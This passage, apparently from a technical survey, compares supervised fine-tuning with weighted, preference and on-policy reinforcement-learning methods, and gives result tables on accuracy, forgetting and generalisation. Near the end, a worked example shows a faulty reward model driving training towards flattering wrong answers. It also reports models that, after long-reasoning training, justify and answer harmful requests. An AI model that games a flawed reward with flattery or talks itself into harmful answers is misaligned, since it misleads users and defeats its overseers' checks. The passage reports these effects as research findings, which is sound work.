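
The bound falls while the reward rises because some successful pulls in the data are of the unreliable lever, and log loss penalises a model that gives those pulls little probability. Filtering has removed the failures that would have shown that this lever is less reliable.

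This example depends on the reward being random. If each response always passes or always fails, and the check is accurate, the filtered data contains only good responses and a perfect imitator earns the maximum reward. The bound is still loose, because with a pass rate of 40% it never exceeds 0.77, even though the model that maximises it earns 1. A loose bound therefore does not by itself mean a worse model. The problem arises when rewards are noisy or have several levels, as with the faulty checker that passes one wrong answer in ten.

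### Tightening the bound with importance weights

To tighten the bound, Qin and Springenberg introduce another distribution $q$ and apply the same inequality to $p_\theta/q$. Their importance-weighted SFT multiplies the log-probability of each kept response by $q(y\mid x)/p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The bound is exact when $q$ equals the current model, so they use a slightly older copy of the model as $q$ and update that copy during training. If training converged between updates, the model's probability of choosing the reliable lever would rise from 50% to 67%, then 80%, then 89%, and approach 100%.

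They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 carefully selected reasoning traces and compared the results with ordinary SFT on the same data.

| Test | Ordinary SFT | Importance-weighted SFT |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 56.7% | 66.7% |
| MATH500 | 94.4% | 94.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 60.6% | 64.1% |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the largest gain amounts to three more solved. The theory also gives little reason to expect a gain here. All the kept traces had the same reward, and Qin and Springenberg had no access to the probabilities of the model that wrote them, so they used the starting model as $p_{\text{ref}}$. The weights were therefore largest for traces whose probability had already risen most during training, which need not be the best ones.

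Weights based on a model's own probabilities can also reinforce themselves. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, analyse Dynamic Fine-Tuning in the same framework and find that training concentrates on a shrinking part of the data. When they trained Llama 2 7B on 10,000 medical questions, Dynamic Fine-Tuning lowered the average score from 31.4 to 29.2, while ordinary SFT raised it to 33.4. Adding a KL penalty to Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which kept the model near its starting point, raised the score to 42.0. Qin and Springenberg limit the problem by clipping the weights.

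### Weighting by a score

If every response has a score, a developer can keep them all and multiply each one's loss by a weight. To imitate $p^\star$ using samples from the reference model, the correct weight follows from the ratio of the two distributions:

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim p^\star}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\mathbb E_{y\sim p_{\text{ref}}}\big[-w\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big],\qquad w=\frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

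With $\beta=0.5$ and the model that is correct 40% of the time, a correct answer has a weight of 2.08 and a wrong one has a weight of 0.28. Since the weight of wrong answers is positive, the loss still pulls their probability up, but less strongly.

Mu and colleagues applied these weights to mathematics problems on which a model has up to five attempts and the only feedback is that its answer was incorrect. They sampled conversations once from the starting model, scored them higher for early success and lower for repeated answers, then ran weighted SFT. They compared this with SFT on five-turn conversations and with UFO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples new conversations throughout training. They measured each method by the average percentage of problems solved within five attempts on three mathematics tests.

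| Model | Before training | Five-turn SFT | Weighted SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 34.8 | 46.7 | 49.5 | 48.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.3 | 36.2 | 41.2 | 39.9 |

Weighted SFT did about as well as reinforcement learning, using close to the same amount of compute as SFT. Its lead over five-turn SFT was larger on three general multiple-choice tests, but a model that learns not to repeat itself can find the right option on such tests by elimination.

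The method has several weaknesses:

- The results depend on $\beta$. A value of 0.1 worked best. Larger values made the weights too similar, and smaller ones concentrated nearly all the weight on a few responses, which made training unstable.
- Weights are relative within a prompt. If all the sampled answers are wrong and have equal scores, each has a weight of 1. Training then gives no direction for improvement and, on average, leaves the model where it started.
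- One weight applies to every token of a response, including a bad step in a solution that ends correctly. Mu and colleagues reduced this problem by training only on the last attempt in each conversation, which gave better results than also training on the rejected attempts.
- Weighting can only strengthen behaviour that appears in the samples. Sampling again from a partly trained model brought a modest further gain.

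Repeating good examples has the same effect as weighting them. Qin and Springenberg include a response once for every quality threshold it exceeds. In a simulated kitchen where a robot performs a series of tasks, ordinary SFT on the best 5% of the data scored 45.6, and quality-based repetition raised the score to 58.2. Adding importance weights raised it to 61.8, close to the 62.5 from training on the complete set of successful demonstrations. The standard deviations over three runs were between 4 and 9 points, so the first gain is more convincing than the second. On walking tasks with expert data, where nearly all the demonstrations were good, repetition made almost no difference.

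The weight can depend on the prompt instead of the response. In *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) let the model attempt each problem twice during training and multiply the demonstration's loss by the share of failed attempts, so a problem solved both times has no effect on that update. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the MATH-500 score was 56.4% before training, 52.2% after ordinary SFT and 57.4% after weighted SFT, so the weights mainly prevented the drop caused by ordinary SFT. Reinforcement learning reached 59.4%, but it used eight attempts per problem instead of two.

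### Quality labels in the prompt

Another option is to keep both good and bad responses and write the result of the check into the prompt. For example, training prompts might end with "Quality: pass" or "Quality: fail", depending on whether the response passed. The developer runs ordinary SFT on all the data and adds "Quality: pass" to every prompt when using the model.

By Bayes' rule, the distribution that the model should learn for passing responses is

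$$p(y\mid x,\text{pass})=\frac{p_D(y\mid x)\,P(\text{pass}\mid x,y)}{P(\text{pass}\mid x)}$$

This is the distribution of the filtered data. In the earlier example, 460 of the 1,000 answers are labelled "pass" and 87% of those are correct, so an ideal model would again be correct 87% of the time. Labels therefore don't correct a faulty checker's errors. They don't solve the lever problem either, since two thirds of the pulls labelled "success" are of the reliable lever.

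Keeping the 540 failed answers in training, with labels, may help the model generalise from limited data, because it can learn from them about the subject and about the difference between good and bad answers. If the labels have little effect on the model's output, however, those answers make it worse. A developer might also request a higher quality than any in the data, but no term in the loss determines how the model responds to a label that was not in training.

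Inoculation prompting uses labels in a similar way, but the label describes the unwanted trait and the developer leaves the label out at test time. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, the models still showed the narrow bad behaviour without the label, and the results depended on the label's wording. These findings suggest that labels only partly separate good behaviour from bad, although the experiments did not test quality labels.

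### Negative examples

Filtering discards bad responses, and the weights $e^{r/\beta}/Z$ are always positive, so neither method directly lowers the probability of a bad response. A negative weight would, because it reverses the sign of that response's loss term. But if any response has a negative total weight, the loss has no minimum, because the optimiser can keep reducing it by making that response less probable.

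If every response had its own parameter, this would do little harm, since a probability of $10^{-9}$ is as good as $10^{-6}$. But in a network, the same parameters produce all the responses. The reversed loss also pushes hardest on tokens that are already improbable, because the gradient on a token's logit grows in magnitude as the token's probability falls.

| Probability of the bad token | Reversed loss, $\log p$ | Its gradient, $1-p$ | Unlikelihood loss, $-\log(1-p)$ | Its gradient, $p$ |
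|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | −6.91 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) reports that negative examples can make the model fail catastrophically. Removing them makes the objective bounded again and turns it into reward-weighted SFT. But the model then stays closer to the distribution that produced the data, which limits how much it can improve before new responses have to be sampled.

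Unlikelihood training keeps the bad examples and trains on them with $-\log(1-p)$, the loss that *PRISM* applies to tokens stating poorly supported facts. Its gradient approaches zero as the token becomes improbable. The loss works poorly for whole responses, because a response of 1,000 tokens usually has a probability so close to zero that the loss and its gradient are negligible from the start. Applying the loss to every token separately avoids this, but also suppresses the ordinary words that a bad answer shares with good ones. The loss also does not specify what the model should write instead. The freed probability goes to the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities, and the most probable of these may be another error.

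Other methods compare responses to the same prompt. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie et al., 2025) describes SFT as a policy gradient in which every demonstrated token has an advantage of 1, where the advantage measures how much better a choice is than average. *GFT* (Gan, Pan et al., 2026) replaces this constant with the response's reward minus the average reward in a group of eight responses, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If six of the eight are correct, each correct response has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. GFT also multiplies the gradient by the token's probability when that probability is below a threshold, so the gradient shrinks for improbable tokens, much as it does in unlikelihood training.

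After this training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 70.5 on a standard mathematics test, compared with 60.7 after ordinary SFT and 66.0 after reinforcement learning. DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct, however, scored 44.8 with this method and 46.5 with ordinary SFT. Half the answers in each group were the model's own, so the comparison with SFT does not isolate the effect of the negative weights.

DPO builds the comparison into the loss. It starts from the earlier formula for the reward in terms of $p^\star$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$, puts the trained model in place of $p^\star$, and inserts the result into the loss that Stiennon and colleagues used for their reward model. The unknown $Z(x)$ cancels because both responses have the same prompt:

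$$\ell=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) brings SFT and DPO into a single theoretical framework, but the two losses use different information. Swapping the two responses changes the DPO loss, so it represents which one is better. The loss is never negative, and its gradient fades as the gap between the responses widens.

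The loss depends only on the gap, however, so the preferred response can also become less probable. With $\beta=0.1$, suppose the log-probability of the preferred response falls by 10 nats and that of the rejected one by 40. The loss drops from 0.69 to 0.05, even though the preferred response has become about 22,000 times less likely. Both responses lose probability to responses outside the comparison, whose quality the loss does not measure.

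DPO can still help considerably, as it did for Olmo 3's factual accuracy. The benefit depends partly on which bad responses the data contains. Reducing the probability of an already rare error has little effect on the model's output, so the most useful negative examples are errors the model actually makes.

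## Demonstrations compared with training on the model's own outputs

Sampling a model's responses is the surest way to find the errors it makes. Those errors do not affect SFT, because the developer chooses the training text before the run begins, and that text usually comes from a source other than the model. In on-policy training, the model generates responses throughout the run, and each update depends on a score for the responses it has just generated.

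### What each objective scores

For one prompt $x$, the two objectives are

$$\text{SFT: minimise }\;\mathbb E_{y\sim p_D}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big],\qquad\text{on-policy: maximise }\;\mathbb E_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

Lambert describes the source of the samples as the key difference. The two models in the ibuprofen example both answer "400" 60% of the time. The rest of the time, model A writes "four hundred" and model B writes "4000". A demonstration of "400" gives both models the same loss. Training on the models' own outputs distinguishes them, because B's outputs include the wrong dose. With a reward of 1 for a correct dose and 0 for a wrong one, A's expected reward is 1 and B's is 0.6. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to a token's logit is $p_v(r_v-\bar r)$, where $p_v$ is the token's probability, $r_v$ is its reward and $\bar r$ is the expected reward.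 For model B this is $+0.24$ for "400" and $-0.24$ for "4000", and for model A it is zero everywhere.

Most of the experiments below use a reinforcement-learning algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which an update has four steps:

1. The model writes several responses to the same prompt.
2. An automatic check or a reward model scores each response.
3. The program subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation.
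4. The optimiser makes responses with a positive result more probable and the others less probable.

The updated model then writes the next group.

On-policy distillation replaces the reward with a teacher model. The student writes a response, and the teacher computes its own probability for each token, given the prompt and the student's preceding tokens. Training reduces the reverse KL divergence, and each sampled token contributes $\log(p_\theta/p_{\text{teacher}})$ to it. If model B writes "4000" with probability 0.4 and the teacher assigns it probability 0.0001, that token contributes 8.3 nats. The student gets feedback on every token rather than one number per response. This feedback also covers the student's own prefixes, which teacher forcing leaves out, and the compounding-error bounds depend on those prefixes.

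In on-policy self-distillation, the teacher is the same model with extra information in its prompt, such as an expert's solution, while the student sees only the question. Kaplan and colleagues used a different form of self-distillation to reduce hallucination, in which they trained the model to keep its predictions close to those of an earlier copy of itself.

### How much models forget

*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compares 19 fine-tuned models with the models they came from. Sixteen were popular public models for mathematics or programming, and the researchers trained the other three to estimate the nutrients in a meal. The table gives average scores before and after SFT.

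| Fine-tuned for | Target skill | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | AIME 2024: 11.3 to 56.0 | Following instructions (IFEval): 71.3 to 52.7 |
| Programming | LiveCodeBench: 20.1 to 55.5 | Following instructions (IFEval): 75.0 to 45.1 |
| Nutrition | Estimation error: 35.3 to 16.4 | Recognising queries that are not about food: 98.8 to 22.6 |

General abilities fell by an average of 33.2 percentage points across eleven comparisons. The two largest falls, of 75 and 76 points, were both in the nutrition models, whose training data contained only English descriptions of meals. One of these models answered "Hello, world!" with a carbohydrate value. Without those two comparisons, the average fall is still 23.7 points. Tang and colleagues compared each model only with its parent, so they did not test whether reinforcement learning would have done less damage.

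*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compares SFT on demonstrations with reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs. The researchers trained instruction-tuned models on one task at a time and measured the gain on that task and the average drop on the others, which included mathematics and two safety tests. For SFT, a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, wrote the demonstrations, and the researchers kept only the correct ones. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

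| Model and target task | SFT: gain, drop | GRPO: gain, drop |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, instructions (IFEval) | 25.2, 27.8 | 18.4, 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, knowledge (MMLU) | 11.1, 38.5 | 14.6, −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic (Countdown) | 25.5, 36.4 | 60.4, −0.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, instructions (IFEval) | 24.2, 5.6 | 17.0, 0.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, knowledge (MMLU) | 9.4, 14.6 | 8.4, 0.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, arithmetic (Countdown) | 10.4, 29.2 | 29.2, −0.3 |

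A poor choice of settings could have produced such a gap. To guard against this, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained dozens of models with different learning rates, batch sizes and schedules and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with the same prompts for SFT and reinforcement learning. At equal accuracy on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept much more of their earlier ability. In larger models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, SFT still improved the chemistry score but weakened other skills.

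### Distance from the starting model

The best predictor of forgetting that Shenfeld and colleagues found for either method was the KL divergence from the starting model to the fine-tuned one, measured on prompts from the new task. In the language models, a quadratic function of this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. In a small image classifier, which they could train to convergence hundreds of times, it explained 96%, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained at most 58%.

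RL's razor is the idea that, among the many ways to solve a new task, on-policy reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the original model. Suppose a model answers a sum with "four" 60% of the time, "4" 20% of the time and something wrong 20% of the time. The nearest distribution with no wrong answers keeps the two correct answers in the same ratio, at 75% and 25%, and its KL divergence from the starting model is $-\ln0.8$, or 0.22 nats. A demonstrator who always writes "4" is also always correct, but that distribution is 1.61 nats from the starting model. A reward for correctness doesn't favour "4" over "four", whereas minimising the SFT loss on these demonstrations pushes the probability of "four" towards zero.

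Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, with a reward of 0 or 1, policy-gradient training converges to the nearest correct distribution. The proof requires nearly exact fitting in each round and a model class with a geometric property that neural networks generally lack. Ordinary gradient steps can overshoot that distribution. In the example, one step of size 1 on the logits raises the ratio of "four" to "4" from 3 to 3.25, and further steps would continue to favour "four", which was already more common. But even a model that always wrote "four" would be only 0.51 nats from the starting model.

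It is less clear why moving away should damage other skills. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proves that demonstrations that favour one wording can be enough to cause such damage in a simple linear classifier, even if every demonstration is correct. The classifier uses the same input features to choose the answer and its wording. When SFT teaches it to prefer the teacher's wording on a new task, this can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers on an old one. If the classifier starts with no preference between wordings, exact policy gradients do not create one. Real language models do have such preferences, so the theorem identifies a possible cause without measuring its importance.

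Chen and colleagues found weaker support for the idea that distance explains forgetting. The correlation between the two was 0.52 across their models, methods and tasks. When they trained Llama-3.2-1B on MMLU, one version of SFT moved the model 39 nats and lowered its scores on other tasks by 34.6 points, while another moved it 48 nats and lowered them by 28.9. Pooling the tasks may understate the relationship, because distances on Countdown were often ten or more times as large as on the other tasks without correspondingly larger drops. GRPO had both the smallest distance and the smallest drop in every case they measured.

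Whether minimising forward or reverse KL preserves more of an old skill can depend on the shape of the model's distribution. Chen and colleagues simulated an old skill and a new one as two peaks of a distribution. When the model was a single bell curve, minimising forward KL, as SFT does, preserved slightly more of the old peak than minimising reverse KL. When the model had a separate curve for each peak, reverse KL preserved the old peak almost completely, while forward KL did not. They argue that language models resemble the second case, but minimising reverse KL also began to cause forgetting when the new peak was far from anything the model already did.

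### The same loss on different text

Unlike SFT, reinforcement learning trains on the model's own outputs, lowers the probability of bad answers and often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The two teams varied these features separately.

| Text used in training | Loss on each response | Forgetting | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model's correct answers | ordinary SFT | large | both teams |
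| Other models' correct and incorrect answers | comparison of pairs | similar to SFT | Shenfeld and colleagues |
| The starting model's correct answers, sampled once | ordinary SFT | large | Chen and colleagues |
| The model's correct answers, resampled before each pass | ordinary SFT | little or none | Chen and colleagues |
| The current model's correct answers, sampled at every step | ordinary SFT | similar to GRPO | Shenfeld and colleagues |
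| Answers by a model trained with reinforcement learning | ordinary SFT | similar to GRPO or slightly larger | both teams |

Five of the six rows use $-\log p_\theta$, yet forgetting among them ranges from severe to almost none, so the formula alone does not cause the forgetting. Negative examples from other models did not prevent it. Removing GRPO's penalty also made little difference, except for Llama models trained on instruction following. The strongest evidence comes from the image classifier, for which Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate the nearest correct distribution directly. SFT on labels from that distribution caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

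The third row is a problem for the simplest version of this account. Sampling from the starting model and keeping the correct answers draws from the nearest correct distribution, yet the trained models forgot a great deal. On MMLU, this kind of SFT moved Llama-3.2-1B 39 nats from its start, compared with 4 for GRPO, even though the target distribution was close. Up to five fixed answers per prompt are a crude sample of a distribution, and two passes over them at a high learning rate may have made the model far too confident in those answers. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting but also the gain. Resampling before each pass replaces the fixed answers with new ones from the current model.

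The form of the objective affects how much a model learns more than how much it forgets. Llama-3.1-8B gained 7.5 points on Countdown with a basic policy gradient that does not compare answers within a group, against 60.4 with GRPO, and showed no forgetting on average with either method. In all the on-policy rows, someone also had to check which answers were correct. The ordinary loss works well on the model's own text once this has been done, but the checking is a separate step.

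### Does SFT only memorise?

Separately from forgetting, which concerns existing skills, researchers dispute whether a newly learned skill carries over to new conditions. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) gave an 11-billion-parameter Llama model a round of SFT, then continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using equal computation. In a card game, the model had to make 24 from four cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt stated the rule each time. A navigation task used compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test.

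| Test with changed rules | Starting point | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation as text, per step | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation with images, per step | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The damage from SFT is clear. The gains from reinforcement learning on the card game were small and depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from a checker. The gain was 0.5 points with one attempt and 6.0 with ten.

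Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the failure and traced it to the prompts. In their version of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, every training prompt named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". When a test prompt renamed them 1 to 4, the model kept using the old words. It did about as well as on ordinary puzzles when the researchers scored its answers by the old names, so it had learned to solve the puzzle but also to ignore the instruction about what to call the moves.

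The SFT loss permits this because, if the rule is the same in every training prompt, a model that reads the rule and one that ignores it have the same loss. When Lin and colleagues gave the moves random names in each demonstration, the model followed new names as well. Adding worked reasoning helped it with larger puzzles, and the combination matched or exceeded reinforcement learning. However, a model already trained with reinforcement learning on each task wrote the reasoning. The experiment therefore shows that SFT can pass on a general skill once another model has learned it. It does not explain why Chu and colleagues' reinforcement learning, which also used a single rule, did not lead the model to ignore the rule. One explanation would be that reinforcement learning moved the model less far from its starting point, which already followed instructions.

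In April 2026, Ren and colleagues reported that whether fine-tuning on demonstrations improves a model outside the training subject depends on training length, data and the base model. After one pass over 20,480 mathematics problems with long reasoning, Qwen3-14B-Base was much better at mathematics but had gained little in other subjects and had become worse at some, as earlier studies had found. After eight passes, most of these scores had risen above the base model's. Repeating problems helped more than adding new ones when the number of updates was fixed at 640. Eight passes over 2,500 problems gave 59.9% on a graduate-level science test, compared with 46.8% for one pass over all the problems. Weaker models gained little from the same data and mainly learned to write at length. Safety deteriorated, particularly after training on long reasoning, because the models generated justifications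 for answering harmful requests and then answered them.

These results do not contradict the findings on forgetting. Ren and colleagues started from base models, which have few assistant habits to lose, while Chen and colleagues and Shenfeld and colleagues started from instruction-trained ones. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one model of each kind on mathematical demonstrations by Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-14B-Base improved on some knowledge and planning tests but got worse on many others, whereas the instruction-trained Gemma-3-12B got worse on every test outside mathematics. Cheng, Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the closer match between the Qwen teacher and the Qwen student, although the different starting points could also have contributed. Reinforcement learning on the same problems also shifted the two models' scores in opposite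 directions on many other tasks, so it does not reliably prevent forgetting.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that earlier comparisons gave SFT too little data. Their reinforcement learning used eight of the model's own responses to each mathematics problem, while SFT usually uses one response. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on different sets of responses and averaged its scores on twelve reasoning tests outside mathematics. Reinforcement learning raised this average from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct response per problem did worse than reinforcement learning, but it did better with responses from the model trained with reinforcement learning than with responses from the stronger Qwen3-14B. SFT on about 39,000 correct responses nearly matched reinforcement learning, and adding 98,000 incorrect responses made the two equal. When a tenth of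 this larger set came from Qwen3-14B and the rest from the model trained with reinforcement learning, SFT did better than reinforcement learning.

Surprisingly, incorrect responses helped. An exact imitator of that dataset would solve its problems only about 28% of the time, so the benefit cannot come from the final answers. Hou and colleagues suggest that many failed solutions contain correct steps. Some of the differences between models may also reflect formatting, since the model trained on one Qwen3-14B response per problem scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, well below chance for questions with up to ten options.

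| Study | Demonstrations | Test | Result of SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | one fixed rule | changed rule | much worse than reinforcement learning |
| Lin and colleagues | varied rules, with reasoning | changed rules, harder puzzles | as good as reinforcement learning or better |
| Ren and colleagues | long, checked reasoning, eight passes | other subjects | better than the base model on most tests, but less safe |
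| Hou and colleagues | up to 138,000 responses, mostly by a model trained with reinforcement learning | other reasoning tests | as good as reinforcement learning or better |

Chu and colleagues' result holds for narrow demonstrations with a fixed prompt, but the later studies show that it is not a general property of the loss. Those studies do not show that reinforcement learning is unnecessary, because in two of the three, a model trained with reinforcement learning wrote most or all of the best demonstrations.

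### Moving demonstrations towards the model

If the source of the text matters so much, a developer could rewrite an expert's demonstrations until they resemble what the model would write, then run ordinary SFT. Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, do this with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method for sampling from a distribution that is hard to sample directly. Starting from the expert's solution $y$, the program repeatedly proposes a changed version $y'$. It rejects $y'$ if the content is no longer equivalent, for instance because the final answer is wrong. Otherwise it accepts $y'$ with probability

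$$\min\left\{1,\;\frac{p(y'\mid x)\,\kappa(y\mid y')}{p(y\mid x)\,\kappa(y'\mid y)}\right\}$$

Here $p$ is the starting model's distribution and $\kappa(y'\mid y)$ is the probability of proposing $y'$ from $y$. If proposals are equally likely in both directions, the program always accepts a version that is ten times as probable as $y$ under $p$, and has a 10% chance of accepting one that is a tenth as probable.

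After enough steps, the solutions follow the model's own distribution restricted to acceptable answers. Filtering the model's samples targets the same distribution, but few or no samples pass the filter when the model almost never solves a problem. Starting from the expert's solution avoids this. In practice, the program works through the text in blocks for a limited number of steps, so it only approximates that distribution.

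On chemistry problems, SFT on the rewritten solutions gave higher accuracy than either SFT on the originals or on-policy self-distillation, and it preserved more of the model's earlier performance. This is further evidence that the ordinary loss can work well on suitable text, although an answer key or a judge model is still needed to determine which rewrites are acceptable. Chen and colleagues' results are also a reason for caution, because their models forgot a great deal after SFT on text that the starting model had written.

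Tang and colleagues avoid further training. The fine-tuned model answers first, and the model it was fine-tuned from is given that answer before writing its own. With the mathematics models, this method scored 53.8 on AIME 2024 and 69.8 on IFEval, close to the better of the two models on each test, but it requires running both models for every query.

### What on-policy training costs

On-policy training requires a way to score the model's outputs, and errors in the scores become part of what the model is trained towards. Suppose a model gives a correct answer 40% of the time and a flattering wrong one 1% of the time, and a faulty reward model scores them 1 and 1.2, with 0 for everything else. By the earlier formula for $p^\star$, the best distribution contains 16% flattering answers at $\beta=0.1$ and 58% at $\beta=0.05$. SFT on careful demonstrations would not push the model towards those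 answers, because the demonstrations would not contain them. Stiennon and colleagues observed this kind of failure when strong optimisation against their reward model made summaries worse.

On-policy distillation replaces the reward with a teacher model, which corrects the student on text the student wrote. The loss is the divergence between their next-token distributions. It is zero only when the student matches the teacher, so the student also learns the teacher's mistakes. Even on the student's own text, this loss, like the SFT loss, cannot score an answer as better than the teacher's.

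Reinforcement learning can also narrow what a model is able to do. Cheng and colleagues found that accuracy with one attempt often rose while the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts fell, especially in mathematics. Both measures improved on a planning task where the base model rarely succeeded. Training raised Qwen's success rate on that task from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

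Reinforcement learning also needs some successful answers to reward. Chu and colleagues found that it failed in every run on the card game when they skipped the initial SFT, because the base model's rambling answers earned no reward. It also failed when too much SFT had fixed the model on the old rule. On-policy distillation doesn't need successful answers, because a teacher can score the tokens of a failed one.

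Limozin and colleagues compared SFT followed by reinforcement learning with methods that mix demonstrations into reinforcement learning from the beginning. After SFT on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, Llama-3.1-8B earned about 60% of the possible reward at the start of reinforcement learning, while the mixed methods started near zero and improved slowly. On mathematics, Llama scored 33.9 with SFT alone, 43.7 with SFT followed by reinforcement learning, and 21.5 with the best mixed method. The order mattered less for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had seen much more mathematics in pretraining and scored 52.2, 57.0 and 53.2 respectively. On tests outside mathematics, Qwen scored 62.5 with one mixed method and 59.9 with SFT followed by reinforcement learning.
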